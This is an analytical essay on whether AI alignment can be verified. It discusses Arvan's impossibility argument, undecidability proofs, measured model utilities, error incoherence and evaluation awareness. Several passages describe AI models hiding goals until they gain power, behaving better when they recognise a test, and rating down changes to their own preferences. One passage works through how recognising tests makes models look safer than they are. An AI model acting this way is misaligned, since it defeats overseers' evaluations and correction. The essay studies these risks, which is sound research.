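The philosopher Arvan calls alignment "a fool's errand". He says that an LLM could face so many situations that the number of functions it might learn is effectively infinite, while researchers can check only a tiny sample. No safety test has given a model real power over humanity, so researchers have to extrapolate from simulations, and Arvan says he has proved that they can never do this reliably.

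Arvan's comparison is a version of an old puzzle about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. All the emeralds people have examined so far fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. Similarly, our experience of bread so far fits both "bread nourishes people" and "bread nourishes people until next Tuesday and then poisons them." If Arvan's comparison showed that we can't forecast an AI system's dispositions, it would also show that we can't forecast whether bread will nourish us.

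It would also undermine his own proposal. He thinks we can get AI systems to behave adequately only the way we get people to, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But deterrence works only on agents that will keep responding to threats as they have before, and the data so far would fit equally well with an agent that will start ignoring threats on a set date.

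Suppose we start out thinking that the honest function is 1,000 times as likely as the one that switches. Both give truthful answers before the date, so a million truthful answers leave the ratio at 1,000 to 1. The same answers would practically rule out a model that lies at random once in every thousand answers, because its chance of giving a million truthful answers in a row is less than 1 in 10^400. So tests before the date are very good at catching a model that lies at random, but they don't help us tell an honest model from one that will start lying later. For that we have to rely on how likely we thought each one was to begin with, or on evidence other than the answers.

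### Evidence besides the answers

We usually prefer "green" to "grue" because it is simpler. Picking out one day in the next ten years takes about 12 bits, so a rule that favors short descriptions makes a switch on any particular day very unlikely. But we want to know whether the model will switch on any of those roughly 3,650 days. Adding their probabilities together removes most of the penalty for naming a particular day and leaves the penalty for having a switch at all.

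Arvan's example also combines two triggers, midnight on a certain date and a gain in power, and only the second might give a model a reason to start lying. As Arvan points out, an agent whose goals people would oppose does best to hide those goals until nobody can stop it. The induction reply is therefore convincing about the date but weaker about power, because a model, unlike an emerald, could have a motive to change. Simplicity may not favor the honest hypothesis either, since "it pursues this goal" is a short description that could imply honesty under supervision and lying afterwards without mentioning a switch.

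Developers who know how a model was trained can see which hypotheses about it their data can't separate. If they rewarded only truthful answers that they could check, "be truthful" and "be truthful when someone can check" earned the same rewards. They can't determine from the training record which rule the model learned, but they can use it to decide what to test next. They also can't use it to rule out a rule that training neither encouraged nor discouraged, such as one about a date that never came up.

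Inspecting a model's internals can provide evidence about its future behavior that collecting more answers can't. Suppose two programs have given identical answers so far, but one will change its behavior on a certain date. Something in that program has to check the date, and a person reading its code could find it. But what an LLM has learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, a position paper by Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), argues that researchers can get causal insight into deceptive or misaligned reasoning by tracing a model's internal computations or altering them and seeing what changes. The paper contrasts this with more familiar explanation tools, which it says find only correlations.

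Arvan replies that this research also covers only a tiny sample of possible conditions. That seems hasty if the model contains a stored trigger, because the trigger exists before it goes off. His reply is stronger if there is nothing to find yet, since a model might form a plan to lie only on discovering that it had power. Similarly, the diner has no stored instruction to order stew when a waiter says "fish". She chooses based on what she likes, so an inspector would have to understand her tastes and how she reasons from them.

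### A program that defies its verifier

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, including the computer scientist Hector Zenil, go further than Arvan. They claim to prove, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's halting problem, that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI systems. They conclude that we should accept some misalignment and let many different AI systems keep one another in check.

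*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a related proof that no verifier can correctly report, for every program, whether all its outputs are acceptable. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code. The program would give an unacceptable output if the verdict were "aligned" and only acceptable ones if it were "misaligned", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

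This program is a higher-order contrarian because it falsifies a forecast of its disposition rather than of a single act. It contains a copy of the verifier and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. A verifier that fails on this program may still be right about a program that steers a ship. So the proof, like the earlier argument about calculators, shows that no method works for every program, but not that any particular useful system is unverifiable.

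Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so if its input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. But an input of only 300 bits would require more than 10^90 checks. Melo and colleagues propose a more practical method, in which a separate judge examines each output and replaces any it rejects with an output it is known to accept.

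This imposes the safe-set condition from outside, so developers wouldn't have to forecast what the network is disposed to do. But they would need a judge that correctly identifies unacceptable outputs, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. For a ship in a narrow channel, the judge would need information about where the other ship was going.

### Preferences across wordings and contexts

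We can't learn from these arguments how consistent existing models are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders.

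They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the gap between the averages equals the spread in the denominator, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the gap is twice as large, it should do so about 98% of the time.

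Larger models' answers fitted this pattern better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of options would form cycles, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cyclic. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

A lack of cycles shows only that a model has a stable ranking. A program that always preferred the longer description would have no cycles either, but it would probably fail some of the other tests. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. The largest models also chose the outcome with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time when they could answer freely, for example when Mazeika and colleagues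 asked which painting they would save from a museum fire.

To see whether wording mattered, Mazeika and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same choices in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and with the questions rephrased. They also asked the questions in the middle of unrelated software work. The rankings remained strongly correlated across these changes. We needed this kind of variety to tell a standing aim from a rule like the one in Ismael's box, although here the results support stable preferences and have nothing to do with defiance.

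The order of the options affected some answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled "A". It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that always picking "A" is a way of expressing indifference, and their statistical model fits better when they average over both orders. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means the utilities describe an average. Someone forecasting GPT-4o's answer to the $3,000 question would do better to know which option came first.

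When a choice is presented more realistically, details of the presentation can matter a lot. A nudge is a feature of the presentation, such as making one option the default, that influences people without removing any options. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) used a benchmark designed to reveal how people make choices, and found that AI agents built on LLMs were typically much more sensitive to nudges than people are. The most advanced reasoning models were less affected, but at a substantial cost.

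Both findings can be true. If a model's preference for x over y is half as large as the spread in the formula, it chooses x 69% of the time. A nudge towards y as large as the spread lowers that to 31%. But if the preference is three times the spread, the same nudge only lowers the figure from 99.9% to 97.7%. A forecaster who knows the model's preferences but not how the choice is presented will therefore do badly on close choices and well on lopsided ones. Developers would want the choice between a safe act and a harmful one to be lopsided in favour of the safe one.

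Arguments might shift a model more than typing errors or unrelated software work do. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates under two configurations, one with proprietary models and one with open models, and analyzed 1,029 comments. A human argued for contrary or extreme positions against the proprietary models, and two other LLMs did so against the open ones. The open models often shifted their opinions and the proprietary ones rarely did, but the difference may be partly due to the challengers. The measure of opinion change also combined meaning with emotional tone and complexity, so a comment could count as a shift partly because its tone had changed.

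We also can't rely on a model's description of its own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they say the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. This is like Ryle's skater, who says the ice is safe but keeps to the edge of the pond. But neither the denials nor the one-letter choices show what the model would do if it actually controlled an ambulance service. The ten-to-one ratio also depends on curves fitted to the model's answers about different numbers of people.

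Further training may change a preference ranking that stays the same when questions are reworded. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 questions to imitate the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and they report that this reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. A forecast of a model's preferences therefore applies to one version of it, and developers have to check it again after each change. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences were reversed, much as Omohundro's argument about protecting utility functions would suggest. But they add that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

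All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier. Consistency increased with size, so newer models may well be more consistent on questions like these, but most of the questions required only a one-letter answer.

### Whether errors follow a pattern

A system with stable preferences could still behave erratically when it has to reason for a long time or take many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by separating two kinds of error. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is due to bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, some of the error is due to variance. With the usual measure of squared error,

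error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For example, suppose that the right answer to a question is 10.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 9 or 13, equally often | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

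The last two rows show that this share doesn't measure the amount of error. A model that went from answering 11 or 15 to answering 9 or 13 would be much more accurate and no more variable, but its error-incoherence would rise from 31% to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually taking at least 30 samples for each question. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

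Question difficulty can't fully explain this result, even though harder questions usually require more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. On the science questions and the software repairs, errors were much more incoherent in attempts longer than the median for that question than in shorter ones, although average accuracy was similar.

The effect of model size was less uniform. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to become less systematic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models made smaller errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to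 pursue it consistently.

These results seem to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models were more coherent. But they mostly asked models for a single letter, a task closer to the easy questions than to a long software repair. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still fail to follow it through a hundred steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Some of Arvan's examples fit this conclusion better than they fit his hypothetical system that hides its goals until it gains power. He mentions that Microsoft's Copilot told a user it could unleash an army of drones and that Google's Gemini told another user to die. A system hiding its goals would have good reason not to say these things.

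That conclusion calls for caution, however, because a model can make consistent errors without having a wrong goal. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it probably has a mistaken belief. An agent with goals can also act inconsistently. When the diner orders fish half the time and stew half the time so that the waiter can't predict her order, her choices vary because of what she values, but the measure gives the same result for her as for someone who can't make up her mind.

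Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they think the training objective roughly matched what people intended. They worry that bias from a badly chosen training objective would dominate as a model improved. A more capable model would then pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

The two kinds of error allow different forecasts. If a model makes the same mistake every time, we can forecast the next one. If it fails at random on 5% of tasks, knowing that disposition lets us forecast about 50 failures in 1,000 tasks, usually between 36 and 64, but not which tasks it will fail.

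Averaging several answers can reduce the random part of the error. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, as theory predicts. In the example above, averaging four independent answers that are each 11 or 15 would reduce the variance from 4 to 1 but leave the squared bias at 9. This works for exam questions, which a model can answer many times, but a ship's AI system can't repeat its entry into the channel and average the results.

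### Models that recognize a test

Testers observe a model in tests, but they need to forecast its behavior in real use. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. If the model behaved differently when it recognized a test, such an increase could make it look safer without any change in its dispositions. The increase alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently.

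Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations in which it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognizes 2% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 9.8% of the time. If it recognizes 20.6%, they will see a rate of 7.9%. If it came to recognize 95%, they would see a rate of 0.5% and underestimate the real one by a factor of 20.

Testers could correct for this by dividing the rate they observe by the share of tests the model didn't recognize. In the example, 7.9% divided by 0.794 gives the true rate of 10%. But the correction works only if testers can tell when the model has recognized a test, and if the model recognizes tests of harmless situations as often as tests of tempting ones. The second condition might not hold, because the most tempting situations might be the least believable.

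A model that always behaved better in tests than in ordinary use would still have a regular disposition. It would have an "if ... then" profile, like the children at the summer camp who were aggressive only in certain situations. We could forecast its behavior well if we knew how it acted both in tests and outside them, but running more tests that it recognized would show us only how it acted in tests. Finks and masks raise the same difficulty. Records of ordinary use could show us much of how it acted outside tests, but not how it would act in situations that have never come up, such as Arvan's example of a model with power over humanity.

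Real use also differs from testing in ways that don't depend on what the model detects. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to a new system, whereas a fixed test doesn't. They imagine AI reservation systems that learn to make phantom bookings. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. They call such adaptations "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". A reservation system might keep the disposition its developers measured but do things they never saw, because the restaurants it was responding to had changed.

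### Reacting to a test and defying a forecast

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is not necessarily contrary. Arvan says that LLMs detect when people are testing them and give the answers they predict will satisfy the experimenters. If so, they act more like the taxi passenger who tips what she thinks the driver expects than like the contrary diner. A contrary model would misbehave during the test if it worked out that its testers expected good behavior.

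We could distinguish these dispositions by telling a model what its testers expect and varying what we say.

| Disposition | Told that the testers expect safe behavior | Told that the testers expect unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to tests and forecasts | As usual | As usual |
| Eager to pass tests | Safe | Safe |
| Compliant with forecasts | Safe | Unsafe |
| Contrary | Unsafe | Safe |

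A model that is eager to pass a test behaves differently from a compliant one only when told that testers expect it to behave badly, and differently from a contrary one only when told that they expect it to behave well. So evidence that a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test is not evidence that it wants to falsify forecasts. If it behaves well even after hearing that testers expect bad behavior, it may be either contrary or eager to pass, and testers would also need to see how it behaves when told that they expect good behavior.

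This experiment is easier to run on AI systems than on people. Researchers can start identical copies of a model from the same point, tell one that a forecaster expects it to answer "A", tell another that the forecaster expects "B", and tell a third nothing. These copies are the equivalent of Lewis's identical glass, which the waiter's case lacked. By repeating the test to average out chance, researchers can measure how the model responds to each forecast on effectively a single occasion.

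Researchers would still have to make sure that the model was responding to the forecast as a forecast. It might seem compliant because it repeats whichever letter it has just read, or contrary because it takes "the forecaster expects A" as a hint that A is a trap. Researchers could compare these results with the model's choices when they mention that another person chose A. They could then vary the subject and the forecaster, and offer the model something it otherwise prefers for doing as forecast, as we did with the poker player and the diner.

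In a different kind of test, researchers would ask a model to choose heads or tails so that an opponent can't guess which. Most LLMs have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects their choice of words. Mazeika and colleagues usually set it to 1, so the model sometimes gives less probable answers. At 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so anyone with an identical copy and the same instructions could in principle predict its choice.

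If a model gave each of two answers a probability of 50% at temperature 1, nobody could predict its choices better than chance, but this wouldn't show that it wanted to surprise anyone. The uncertainty would come from a random number generator that its developers could switch off.
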